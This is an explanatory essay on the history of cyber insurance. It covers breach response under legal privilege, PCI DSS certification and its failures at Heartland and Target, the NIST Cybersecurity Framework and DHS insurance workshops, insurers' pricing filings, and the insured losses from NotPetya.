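In these years, insurers had little influence over their customers' security before a breach but considerable influence over what happened afterwards. Most offered a breach panel, a list of approved law firms, investigators and other specialists whose fees the policy covered. Woods and Wolff report that insurers used their buying power to negotiate lower fees and compared the quality of the firms' work across claims. This meant that companies that had never dealt with a breach got experienced help at a discount.

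Because lawsuits were the main expense, some insurers found that the best way to limit it was to bring in a lawyer at once. The lawyer, often called a breach coach, would hire the investigators and direct their work. In American lawsuits, someone suing a company can normally demand its relevant documents, including a report that explains how its security failed. But attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and can extend to consultants whom a lawyer hires to help give that advice. Work-product immunity also protects documents that a company or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit they reasonably expect. The findings are therefore more likely to stay out of court if the investigator works for the lawyer rather than directly for the company.

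Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, describe how this became routine. They interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. Some interviewees described "breach mills", law firms that handled thousands of incidents a year for insurers at low hourly rates and followed much the same procedure each time. According to one industry guide, lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 incidents in 2018.

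### The reports that nobody wrote

Privilege proved unreliable. In 2019 a hacker stole the data of about 100 million customers of the bank Capital One. The bank's lawyers hired the security company Mandiant, which wrote a full account of the breach, including which defences had failed and what the bank should fix. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give that report to the customers who were suing it. The court reasoned that the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway. Capital One had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and it had passed the report to technical staff and managers.

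Many lawyers concluded that it was safest not to have a written report. Of the 23 lawyers who discussed the matter with Schwarcz and colleagues, none always asked for one, and about half normally told investigators not to produce one. Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to give this instruction. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report less than one time in twenty, because it would have to list "all the screw ups". Several lawyers also kept recommendations out of writing, in case the client ignored one and then suffered another breach that following it would have prevented.

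Interviews cannot show how common a practice is, and these took place well after the first panels appeared. But the researchers spoke to lawyers from 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, so the practice was hardly marginal.

Some lawyers defended not putting recommendations in writing, arguing that investigators could give their advice orally. One investigator replied that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block. Oral advice can also be lost when staff leave, and an IT director who wants money for better security has a weaker case without an outside expert's written recommendation.

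The insurer also loses out. It often pays for the lawyer and the investigator, yet lawyers frequently refuse to show it anything in writing, because sharing a document with an outsider can forfeit the legal protection. When they refuse, the insurer knows what the breach cost but not which security control failed. An insurer may have a good argument that it shares its customer's interests and so isn't an outsider, but no court had directly decided this for cyber insurance.

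The existing reports can also mislead, because lawyers were more willing to request a report when the client's security had been good. In a hypothetical set of 100 breaches, 70 occur at firms without a second login factor and 30 at firms with one. If investigators write reports for 10% of the first group and 40% of the second, the insurer sees seven reports from firms without the second factor and twelve from firms with it. Most of the reported breaches are then at firms with the second factor, so the insurer might decide that it isn't worth a discount. More reports would not correct this error if lawyers kept requesting them selectively.

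Fear of liability led firms to buy insurance, but it also gave insurers and their lawyers a reason not to record the causes of losses, which made it harder to use insurance to improve security. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting investigation documents from use in lawsuits, whether or not a lawyer is involved in the investigation, and in return requiring firms to disclose specific technical evidence about each attack.

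### Attacks outside the notification laws

These laws required companies to disclose only breaches of personal data. A company had no duty under them to tell anyone about an attack that closed its website for two days, a spy who copied its product designs, or ransomware that locked its files without giving the attackers access to personal records. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, write that most victims of such attacks kept quiet because they feared lawsuits, attention from regulators or damage to their reputation.

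They argue that this is why most cyber policies were at first "just data breach insurance". That fits the decade after 2007 better than the earliest policies, most of which covered the customer's own losses. But it helps to explain why insurers gained experience with data breaches and had so little with other losses. An underwriter in 2015 could look up hundreds of disclosed data breaches. There was still no comparable public record of how often attacks stopped businesses from working and for how long, which AIG had asked technology officers about around 2000. Congress did not pass a general reporting requirement for attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, after ransomware had surprised insurers.

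## The payment card security standard and the growth of security audits

California's law made firms report stolen data but set no rules for protecting it. The card companies did set such rules, because thieves could turn card numbers into money and the banks that issued the cards had to cover much of the loss from fraud. At first each company had its own programme, such as Visa's Cardholder Information Security Program, and retailers that took several kinds of card complained about having to follow several sets of rules. In December 2004 the companies published a common set, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded a council to maintain it in September 2006.

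The standard has 12 requirements, which the retailer Michaels broke down into more than 220 smaller ones. They range from installing firewalls and software patches to training staff. The central rule bars firms from keeping the data on a card's magnetic stripe, which criminals need to make a working copy. Firms that keep card numbers must make them unreadable, for example by encrypting them.

### Who must comply, and who checks

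PCI DSS applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data, including shops, banks and payment processors. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) explain in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* that the scrutiny a shop faces depends mainly on how many card transactions it handles. All shops fill in a self-assessment questionnaire and pass a quarterly scan, in which a scanning company probes their systems over the internet. Those with more than six million transactions a year must also have an on-site audit by a qualified security assessor, who inspects their systems and interviews staff. Shops with one to six million may need an audit, and smaller ones do not.

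Most shops are small, so the system relies heavily on their own answers to security questionnaires. The longest has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could verify only 31 of the answers. They found no direct legal penalty for answering falsely.

### Enforcement by contract

No US federal law requires firms to follow the standard, though a few states refer to it in their laws. The card companies enforce it through a chain of contracts. Visa, for example, has agreements with banks, and a shop needs an agreement with one of those banks to accept Visa cards. If the shop breaks the rules, Visa can fine the bank, which can recover the money from the shop. The card companies can also stop a shop from accepting their cards.

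The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), the record of a March 2009 hearing, shows how effective this was at getting firms to take part. Michael Jones, the chief information officer of Michaels, testified that a retailer like his could not survive without taking Visa. Visa had also offered $20 million in incentive payments, and about 90% of large US merchants had shown that they complied. By contrast, very few British organisations had adopted BS 7799 by 1996, when they had no comparable financial reason to.

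The subcommittee's chairwoman, Yvette Clarke, said compliance could cost the largest merchants as much as $18 million a year. David Hogan of the National Retail Federation called the standard a tool for moving risk from banks and card companies to everyone else. He and Jones said that shops kept card numbers mainly because banks asked for them when a customer disputed a charge. Visa's witness replied that Visa did not require this, though Jones pointed out that retailers dealt with their banks rather than with Visa. Jones also complained that Michaels had to decrypt its card numbers before sending them to its bank, which would not accept them encrypted.

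### ISO 27001 and SOC 2

Outside the card business, companies began to ask their suppliers for two other kinds of evidence. The first was a certificate based on BS 7799. In 1998 the British Standards Institution added the specification that assessors needed to certify firms, and in 2005 that specification became an international standard, ISO 27001. To get a certificate, a firm must show an outside assessor that it identifies its security risks, chooses controls to deal with them and regularly reviews the results. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

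An ISO 27001 certificate attests that a firm manages security in an organised way, but not that each control is strong. The firm also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. If a software company certifies only its data centre, the certificate provides no evidence about the security of its programmers' laptops.

American customers more often ask for a SOC 2 report, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced in 2011. An accounting firm examines the supplier's controls against a set of security criteria and, if the supplier wishes, criteria for availability, confidentiality, privacy and accurate processing. In a Type 1 report, the firm gives its opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

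In a SOC 2 audit, the supplier writes the description of its system and proposes the controls, and the accountants usually test a sample. If one control is a quarterly review of who can log in, they look for records of the reviews. They don't have to try to break in, so a SOC 2 report can be accurate even if a skilled attacker could enter the system.

### Heartland, Hannaford and Target

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for about 230,000 merchants. In late October 2008 Visa alerted it to fraud on cards that customers had recently used at those merchants. In January 2009 Heartland found malicious software that had been copying card data as it passed through the company's systems. Woods and Wolff put the theft at more than 100 million card numbers.

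Heartland Payment Systems' *Form 10-K/A*, its amended annual report for 2008, states that an outside assessor had confirmed the company's compliance every year since the standard began, most recently in April 2008. The report adds that industry rules did not require the company to encrypt card data in transit during processing, which is when the thieves copied it. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, repeated this point to a Senate committee (*Statement of Robert Carr*, 2009). The council's general manager, Robert Russo, told the House hearing that other parts of the standard should have stopped such an attack or at least given warning of it. He also said that many merchants could not immediately afford such encryption if the council made it compulsory.

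Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies and sought fines from the banks that sponsored Heartland. Heartland returned to the list after passing a new assessment in April 2009. Heartland Payment Systems' *Form 10-K* for 2009 gives the cost of the breach that year as $128.9 million, of which $17.6 million was for lawyers, investigators and similar help. Most of the rest was for charges from the card companies and for settlements, including one of up to $60 million that Visa (2010) announced for banks that had issued the stolen cards. The card companies could evidently impose heavy costs through their contracts, without a statute.

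Carr blamed the assessors. In an interview excerpted in InfoSec News' *Heartland CEO on Data Breach*, he called their audits "of no value whatsoever" and said they hadn't known that attackers were using the same method against other companies. He had an obvious interest in blaming someone else. But even Rich (2009), who criticized his position in *An Open Letter to Robert Carr, CEO of Heartland Payment Systems*, agreed that the standard and its audits could not be relied on to prevent breaches, though he argued that they were improving security in the industry.

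The grocery chain Hannaford had an even less useful certificate. On 27 February 2008, it learned that criminals had stolen card numbers from its network and were using them. It was certified as compliant the next day, while the intruders were still in the network.

Target lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013. Rahaman and colleagues, a secondary source here, report that Target also had compliant status, and they blame insecure practices inside its network. Woods and Wolff report that before the breach, some insurers had turned Target away when it tried to buy more than its $100 million of cover. This may have had less to do with Target's security than with insurers' reluctance to risk large sums on any one customer.

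After the breach, many insurers reduced the amount they would contribute to a large firm's tower of cover. By 2014, large businesses that might once have obtained $300–350 million of cover could often get no more than about $250 million. The lower limits protected insurers from another huge claim but did not help retailers work out which parts of their networks to fix.

### Was any breached firm compliant?

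Russo testified that the card companies had never found a breached firm that was fully compliant at the time of the breach. Eight years later, Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* made the same claim about the breaches the company had investigated. If this is right, the audits of Heartland and Target may have been accurate when they were done, and the firms' security may have slipped afterwards.

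However, a firm that must meet more than 220 requirements will often fail at least one. Suppose a firm has a 99% chance of meeting each requirement on any given day, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all 220 is 0.99 to the power of 220, or about 11%. Investigators who visited firms at random would then find that about nine in ten were not fully compliant, whether or not anyone had attacked them.

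Verizon's figures give a rough idea of how many companies fall short of the standard. In 2016 companies that failed an interim assessment lacked 13% of the controls on average, while the average across all companies was 5.8%. Since companies that passed lacked none, about 45% must have failed. The 100% rate among breached firms is much higher, which is some evidence that following the standard helps. But investigators search harder after a breach than assessors do in a routine assessment, and card companies have a reason to find violations because these strengthen their claims to compensation. The comparison also doesn't show that a missing control let the attackers in.

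Russo compared the situation to a house that passes a fire insurer's inspection and burns down three months later because the owner let the smoke detector batteries run out. Congressman Ben Ray Luján replied that an inspector responsible for monitoring the house would have failed, and that nobody had that job for card security. Russo confirmed that the merchant monitored itself between audits.

### A flawed shop gets its certificates

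To test the remote scans, Rahaman and colleagues built a working online shop and planted 35 security flaws in it, 29 of them detectable from outside. Industry rules required fixing 26 of these 29 before the shop could pass. The researchers then ordered scans from six companies, including four on the council's approved list. After each scan they fixed only what the company required and ordered another, until the shop passed.

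All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws:

| Scanner | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |

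Scanners 1 and 4 have identical results because the cheaper company used the more expensive company's equipment. None of the six scanners detected that the shop sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection. They also missed two login forms through which an attacker could send commands to the database.

Some of these failures were technical. The researchers also tried four general website scanners, which missed most of the same flaws, so the card scanners were not unusually bad at finding them. Passing a shop with known flaws is harder to excuse. All six scanners found that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should mean automatic failure, but only two required a fix. When scanners 1 and 4 passed the shop, 18 flaws remained. They had already found seven of these, though two of the seven were optional to fix.

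To see whether real shops had similar problems, the researchers checked 1,203 websites that took card payments, using a gentler tool to avoid disrupting them. Of these sites, 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. The problem is probably less serious than this figure suggests, because the most common such flaw, found at 63% of sites, was a missing safeguard on code loaded from other companies. The researchers also had to assume that most of the sites had passed a scan. Neither part of the study tested on-site audits, which examine much more than a scanner can.

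### When the audited firm pays the auditor

Shops choose and pay their own scanning companies, so a strict company may lose customers. Rahaman and colleagues raise this as a possible reason for lenient scans. People have complained about the arrangement since the council was founded. Vaas (2007) reported in *Security Experts* that some merchants wanted the cheapest and easiest certificate they could get. Jeremiah Grossman, a security company's technology chief, told her that "the entire system seems to be set up not to find vulnerabilities".

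A shop can have a financial reason to prefer a lenient assessor. Suppose a strict one would make it spend $50,000 a year on improvements that cut its annual chance of a $10 million breach from 2% to 1%. The improvements reduce expected losses by $100,000 a year, so they are worth making overall. But if banks and cardholders would bear $7 million of the cost of a breach, the shop's own expected saving is only $30,000 a year, which is $20,000 less than it would spend.

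Fines and settlements can correct this by making the shop pay the full cost, as the card companies tried to do with Heartland. They work less well if the shop would go bankrupt before paying, or if its managers trust the certificate and think a breach is unlikely. They also don't directly punish the assessor. Inspectors who worked for early cyber insurers had a better reason to be strict, because their employers would have to pay for losses caused by a flaw they missed.

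*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes the same conflict in the testing of payment equipment, where manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories. In the official schemes, a government body can revoke a laboratory's licence for poor work. The researchers knew of no case where this had happened, while laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business. A criminal could use a paperclip to tap one card terminal that had supposedly passed an evaluation. No government body had certified the terminal, and the researchers could not find out which laboratory had tested it.

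The PCI council has more control over its scanning companies than this. It tests them before approving them, and it told Rahaman and colleagues that it routinely warns or removes them when their customers complain. But a merchant is more likely to complain about a scan that wrongly fails its website than about one that wrongly passes it. Secretly testing the companies on deliberately flawed online shops, like the one the researchers built, would be a better check.

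### A floor for the worst performers

The main defence of PCI DSS is that it sets a minimum, which forces the firms with the worst security to improve. Visa's witness at the House hearing, Joseph Majka, said attackers usually got in by simple methods that the standard already addressed. He also said breached firms used to hold up to five years of card data, and that the standard had led merchants to delete it. A thief who broke in would then find much less to steal. Jones, who disliked the standard, agreed that card data was safer than before, though he thought it would probably have become safer anyway.

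Clarke asked for hard evidence that the standard had reduced breaches or fraud, and neither Russo nor Majka could give a figure. Majka pointed out that nobody knows how many breaches the standard has prevented.

The scanner experiment offers weak evidence that even poor scans remove the crudest mistakes. To pass any of the six scans, the researchers had to remove three flaws: a database with no password, folders that any visitor could browse, and a risky web server setting. On the 1,203 real websites, the tool never found the first two and found the third on only 4%. By contrast, 14% of sites failed to force an encrypted connection, a flaw that no scanner noticed. But safer default settings in new software could have had the same effect as the scans, and the tool also found no weak encryption, even though one of the scanners missed that flaw entirely.

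A minimum standard can also make firms complacent once they have met it. Clarke said that for millions of businesses the standard had become "the ceiling and not the floor". The retailers wanted the card companies to redesign the payment system so that stolen numbers would be less useful. Clarke cited Britain, where cards with chips and PINs had helped cut one category of fraud losses from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. Criminals responded by using counterfeit British cards in countries that hadn't made the change.

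### What a certificate tells an insurer

Audits looked like a cheap replacement for the inspections that had cost insurers $20,000 or more per customer. According to *Market Incentives* (Decker, 2024), underwriters do consider standards such as the ISO 27000 series, which includes ISO 27001. But a certificate that almost every applicant has does little to distinguish between them. Suppose 90% of merchants are compliant and have a 2% annual chance of a breach, while the others have a 6% chance. The average is 2.4%, so a compliant merchant's premium should be only about 17% below the average. An underwriter could use the certificate to identify the riskiest tenth of applicants, but would need other information to rank the rest.

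The certificate can also put the customer's insurance at risk. Decker notes that cover may be void if a firm says in its application that it meets standards it doesn't meet. A shop that relied on a lenient scan could make this mistake in good faith and discover it only when it needed the insurance to pay for a breach.

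## The NIST Cybersecurity Framework and the hope that insurers would enforce it

The card companies could impose a security standard because shops depended on cards. Federal regulators had approved compulsory security standards for the main US power grid in 2008. Much other critical infrastructure had none, and in 2012 the US Senate considered a bill to change that. The Cybersecurity Act, sponsored by Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins, would originally have let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set security requirements for the most critical infrastructure. After the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected, the sponsors made the standards voluntary and offered incentives for following them. The bill still fell short of the 60 votes it needed to proceed, in August and again in November.

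President Obama then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 12 February 2013 that told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to produce a voluntary cybersecurity framework within a year. NIST develops technical standards but does not regulate companies. It asked for written comments, held five public workshops around the country and released a draft in October. Version 1.0 came out on 12 February 2014.

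The order also directed federal departments to identify what might persuade firms to adopt the framework. In August 2013 the White House published a list of eight possible incentives, and insurance was at the top.

### How the framework works

The framework divides security into five functions, 22 categories and 98 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome and leaves the method to the firm.

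| Function | Purpose | Example of an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Know what needs protecting and from what | The firm has an inventory of its devices |
| Protect | Make attacks less likely and less damaging | The firm makes backups and tests them |
| Detect | Notice attacks quickly | The firm monitors its network |
| Respond | Contain an attack | Staff know their roles in an incident |
| Recover | Get back to normal | The firm carries out a recovery plan |

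A firm using the framework first writes a "current profile" of the outcomes it already achieves, then a "target profile" of those it wants. It then ranks and funds the work needed to close the gap. A hospital might find that it makes backups every night but has never tried to restore its records from them. The firm can also place itself in one of four tiers, from "partial", where it handles risks as they come up, to "adaptive", where it keeps adjusting to new threats. For technical detail, the framework refers readers to existing standards such as ISO 27001.

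The framework has no pass mark, and NIST issues no certificate. A firm can set itself an easy target, meet it, and truthfully say that it uses the framework. This flexibility made the framework acceptable to industries that had opposed the bill, but it also meant that an insurer could learn very little from a firm's claim to use it.

Version 1.1, released in April 2018, added material on suppliers and on checking users' identities. Version 2.0, released in February 2024, added a sixth function, "govern", which covers who in the organisation is responsible for security decisions. A May 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use the framework, but it remained voluntary for most private firms. A 2018 Ohio law gave companies that followed it, or another recognised framework, a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. NIST later took the same voluntary approach to AI.

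The best-known adoption figures come from the research firm Gartner, which estimated that 30% of US organisations used the framework in 2015 and forecast 50% by 2020. Neither figure is a good measure of security, because a firm that consulted the framework once may count as a user, just like one that reorganised its defences around it. There were also no certificates, and so no register of users to count. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most of the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had no method for determining how far their sectors had adopted the framework.

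### The theory behind the insurance workshops

Even before the framework existed, DHS had started asking whether insurers could do the enforcing. On 22 October 2012, between the two Senate votes, about 60 insurers, risk managers, security specialists, academics, infrastructure operators and officials met in Arlington, Virginia, for the first of four such sessions up to 2014.

The theory resembled Schneier's 2001 forecast. Insurers would learn from claims which security controls worked, and charge less to firms that had them. Policies usually last a year, so insurers can revise their terms much faster than a legislature can amend a law. The Department of Homeland Security's *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012) reports that the computer scientist Tyler Moore said a bigger market might also turn discounts into a measure of security. A manager could compare the price of a control with the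 premium reduction it earned.

The hope that insurers would improve cybersecurity was modeled on fire insurance. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2016), Tom Finan, who had worked on the department's inquiry, said the hope was that brokers and underwriters would identify the cybersecurity equivalents of sprinklers. The department found that "while they may get there one day, they are not there yet".

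At the first workshop, insurers and their customers had said that part of the difficulty was the lack of commonly agreed standards, practices or metrics for managing cyber risk, which made it hard for insurers to compare companies. Participants thought that broad agreement on benchmarks, with federal support, would do much to solve this. The framework supplied a benchmark 16 months after the workshop. But participants had also said that insurance worked best for breaches of personal data, because there was ample public data on those, and the framework did nothing to produce data on other attacks.

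### A shared record of incidents

A single insurer would have struggled to learn which controls work, even with excellent records. Suppose a control halves a firm's annual chance of a serious loss, from 2% to 1%. An insurer would need to observe about 2,300 firms with the control and 2,300 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual level of statistical significance. An insurer with 1,000 customers, half of whom have the control, would need more than four years, by which time attackers may have changed their methods. Ten such insurers could do it in under six months if they pooled their records. In practice they would need more data, because firms with one good control tend to have others, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

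Hemenway (2014) reported in *Cyber-incident sharing needed to grasp risk, says industry* that insurers told DHS they needed a way to share incident data before they would take on more cyber risk. DHS developed the idea into a repository of anonymised incident reports. In a message on the website of Advisen, an insurance data company, the department promised further work on what to collect, how to encourage voluntary sharing and how the repository would run.

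Castelli (2015), in *DHS panel identifies information-sharing categories to support cyber insurance*, reported that the proposal's success would depend on whether victims would share specific details of their security shortcomings. Breach lawyers were telling investigators not to write those details down. Anonymizing the reports would not have solved this, since someone would still have had to write them. Many customers were also wary of their own insurers. Pain and Romanosky found in 2026 that policyholders still underused insurers' prevention services, partly because they worried that sharing information would affect their future prices and cover.

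In December 2020 the repository was still under discussion. *Cybersecurity Insurance*, a web page of CISA, the DHS agency that had taken over the work, described the agency as "facilitating dialogue" about how a repository could help. *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository* (Livesay, 2025) describes RAND recommending a similar repository more than a decade after the first workshop. By then Congress had passed a 2022 law that made reporting compulsory for critical infrastructure.

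### What the insurers' filings contained

The best evidence of what insurers did in these years is *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019). Insurers' filings with state regulators for admitted policies are public and include application forms and price formulas. The researchers downloaded 235 filings made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017, out of a national total they estimated at 2,000 to 3,000. Many filings were incomplete. After removing duplicates, they had 67 policies (15 of them from large insurers' websites), 34 application forms and 69 pricing schedules.

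The policies were fairly similar, although people in the industry had told the researchers that policies varied too much for a sample to be informative. The researchers found 17 kinds of covered loss, 88% of which had appeared by the time they had read six policies. The four most common were costs of cleaning up after an incident, including legal claims, public relations and notifying the people affected. Exclusions varied more. Almost half the policies excluded extortion or ransom payments, while about a third covered them.

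The application forms covered 118 topics between them, but the median form had only 26 questions. Insurers asked most about the amount and type of personal data a firm held, and some asked detailed questions about the payment card standard. They asked little about the firm's technology. When they asked about security policies, they mostly asked whether the firm had one, not what was in it. Only one form had a question about how much the firm spent on security.

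None of the forms mentioned the NIST framework, and only one mentioned an ISO standard. Some of the forms were older than the framework, which partly explains its absence, and insurers told the researchers that they were starting to include it. But the researchers saw no substantial change in the length, style or content of the documents over the decade. Insurers could have revised their questions every year as they learned from claims, but there is little sign in the filings that they did.

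### Where the prices came from

In 56 of the filings, insurers explained to the regulator how they had set their prices. Some relied on outside reports, some on their underwriters' experience, and some apparently guessed. One insurer had received no claims in three years. Another estimated the trend in cyber losses from ten years of fiduciary claims, which concern the mismanagement of other people's money. A third estimated the frequency of attacks partly from the Computer Security Institute's 2011 survey, part of the series that had begun in 1996 with a response rate below 9%.

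Several insurers copied their competitors. In slides also titled *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues translate one insurer's explanation of this as "We're using someone else's guess." Insurance professionals told the researchers that the practice was common and appropriate, and a newcomer with no claims may well do better by copying an established insurer than by guessing. But if most insurers copy, their prices will be similar whether or not the original prices were right.

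The pricing schedules fell into four types:

| Pricing method | Schedules (of 69) |
|---|---|
| One price for every customer | 15 |
| One price for each hazard group | 4 |
| A base price adjusted for factors such as size, sector and past claims | 11 |
| The same, with further adjustments for security | 39 |

The single prices, which did not depend on a firm's security, were mainly for small businesses. In one example from the slides, the insurer put the annual chance of a computer attack at 0.2% and the average cost at $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60. It set the premium at $153 so that 35% would be left after paying the expected claims.

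The more elaborate schedules worked by multiplication. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, studied 26 of them from California and give this example:

price = base rate × deductible factor × limit factor × hazard class factor

For a retailer with $50 million in revenue that wanted $1 million of cover and a $25,000 deductible, the price was $5,225 × 0.95 × 1 × 1, or $4,964. In the reproduced part of the schedule, the base rate for a firm of this size was 2.7 times the rate for the smallest firms. The riskiest class of business paid 2.4 times as much as the safest.

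Of the 69 schedules, 30 took no account of security, and it is harder to say how much security mattered in the other 39. One insurer in the slides asked whether a firm had a written security policy and whether it reviewed the policy every year. The insurer multiplied the price by between 0.80 and 0.90 if the firm answered yes to both questions, and by between 1.10 and 1.20 if it answered no to both. On a $5,000 premium, those answers could make a difference of up to $2,000. That is at least as large as the effect of sector in another schedule, where the factors ran from 0.85 for accountants and builders to 1.20 for hospitals and universities. But a firm could get the discount with a policy that its staff never followed.

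These results may not apply to the largest customers, who often bought policies outside the admitted market, where insurers don't have to publish prices.

### Why the discounts changed little

Woods and Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, interviewed nine underwriters at Lloyd's of London, who typically dealt with international clients. The underwriters offered discounts for good security, but based them on a general impression and could not put a number on the effect of any one control. As one said, "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs".

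Even a generous discount would have been small next to the cost of most controls. A 20% discount would save the retailer above about $1,000 a year, which is a tenth of the cost of a control that runs to $10,000 a year. Woods and Moore compare this to encouraging people to go to university by offering students cheaper cinema tickets. A discount can still help the insurer by attracting firms that already have good security, which reduces adverse selection, but it doesn't make those firms any safer.

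They also question whether insurers should be expected to offer larger discounts. Insurance covers only some of the losses from an attack, so a control usually benefits the firm more than its insurer, and a rational firm would already have any control that was worth its cost. This assumes that firms know which controls are worth the cost, but DHS had hoped insurers would tell them that. A better theoretical argument for larger discounts is that one firm's security may also protect other firms covered by the same insurer, so the insurer benefits several times over. None of the underwriters mentioned this.

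### Competing to ask fewer questions

By the mid-2010s, around 500 insurers offered some form of cyber insurance in the United States, and the business was very profitable. According to Woods and Wolff, the median loss ratio for US cyber policies in 2018 was 35%. At that ratio, an insurer could stop asking about security, see its claims double and still pay out only 70 cents of each premium dollar. Insurers therefore had little to lose by being lenient about security, and they could gain customers.

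This was a soft market, a period of falling prices and broad cover. Companies chose insurers with the shortest questionnaires and the fewest required controls, and brokers encouraged this by directing clients to those insurers. Brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, so a broker who spent extra time documenting a client's good security to get a lower price would earn less for more work.

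For large clients, brokers often replaced the form with meetings or calls in which several underwriters asked questions, some of which went unanswered. One underwriter told Woods and Moore that a firm could buy insurance without naming the suppliers it depended on. Without those names, an insurer could not have worked out how many of its customers relied on the same hosting company, however carefully it tried to limit accumulation risk.

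Insurers also enforced little after the sale. In one well-known case, Columbia Casualty paid for the hospital group Cottage Health to settle a lawsuit over a data breach, then sued the group in 2015 to get the money back. It argued that Cottage had left systems on their factory settings and used software too old to receive security patches, contrary to what it had said in its insurance application. Woods and Moore report a widespread view that Cottage should have negotiated the terms Columbia relied on out of the contract. Insurers had a commercial reason not to dispute claims, because customers who expect a dispute will buy from someone else.

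The card companies avoided this problem by writing one standard together and making sure none of them relaxed it. Woods and Moore think insurers who did the same would probably break competition law. Insurers could also apply less pressure, since a firm that one insurer turns down can try another or go without insurance. Many underwriters wanted prices to rise across the market so that they could ask harder questions without losing customers. Prices did rise after the ransomware losses of 2019 to 2021, but insurers kept competing. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes a description of the market as "still somewhat of a race to the bottom on price", although applicants by then needed basic controls to qualify.

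### The case for a shared vocabulary

The framework may have been useful to insurers even though it hardly affected their prices. Before 2014, an underwriter might have had to compare a hospital that followed ISO 27001 with a manufacturer that followed its own rules. The framework's references to other standards let both firms describe their security under the same headings. It could also help a company question its suppliers, or spare a regulator from writing a new list of requirements. Ohio's lawmakers, for example, could name the framework in their statute.

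Insurers did eventually use the framework this way. Decker describes an assessment tool from the broker Marsh that identifies 12 key controls, matches them to the framework and can place a client in a security tier. A client that already uses the framework should find the assessment easier to complete. How much time or money this saves is unknown, and the framework's vocabulary has spread unevenly. *Does Cyber Insurance promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024) compared application forms with the NIST framework, ISO 27001 and the British scheme Cyber Essentials, and found that the forms still underrepresented many of the recommended controls.

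An underwriter also can't tell from a common vocabulary which of the framework's 98 outcomes prevent the most losses. Marsh chose its 12 controls using claims data and questionnaires from its clients, and published the list in April 2022, eight years after the framework came out.

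## The NotPetya attack of 2017 and losses that strike many firms at once

In the mid-2010s a firm could buy cyber insurance without naming the suppliers it depended on. On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya attackers used one such supplier, a Ukrainian maker of accounting software, to damage computers in at least 64 countries. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Lessons for the Insurance Industry Continue Three Years After NotPetya* (2020) reports that the attack has been called the most devastating cyberattack in history.

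*Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, describes how NotPetya spread. By April 2017 intruders had got into the systems of the company behind M.E.Doc, a program that firms in Ukraine used to send tax and invoice data to the government. They tampered with the program's routine updates, which customers' computers installed automatically. In June NotPetya began to scramble files and to spread by itself through each victim's internal network. It displayed a ransom demand, and some victims paid within hours.

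The American drug company Merck received the tampered updates through a server in its Ukrainian office. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in all. The infections disrupted manufacturing, research and sales. NotPetya also hit companies in Russia, including the oil producer Rosneft. According to The Irish Times' *Mondelez sues Zurich over 100m cyberhack insurance claim*, the US and British governments blamed Russian hackers who were attacking the Ukrainian government, and the Kremlin denied involvement.

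### Where the insured losses fell

The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. Woods and Wolff report that insurance covered about $3 billion of this, and that $300 million of the claims came under affirmative cover, which a policy grants expressly for cyber losses. Insurers classed the rest as silent cover, which may exist because an older policy neither includes nor excludes a new kind of loss. Most of the silent cover came from property policies that also paid for lost business.

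The insured losses were also concentrated in a few companies. Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss* reports that PCS, a firm that adds up insurers' losses from catastrophes, estimated the total at just under $3.3 billion. Merck accounted for about $2 billion of that, and three other companies together accounted for about $1 billion. Merck's cyber policy paid $250 million, while all the other victims combined collected well under $100 million from theirs.

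PCS's figure of $1.75 billion for Merck's property insurance is probably too high. It equals the most that the policies could have paid, but Merck's loss was about $1.4 billion, according to Masters (2022) in *Insurance in Times of War*, and the first $150 million fell within its deductible. That left at most $1.25 billion for insurers to pay. Correcting the figure lowers the total to about $2.8 billion, and silent cover still makes up nearly nine-tenths of it.

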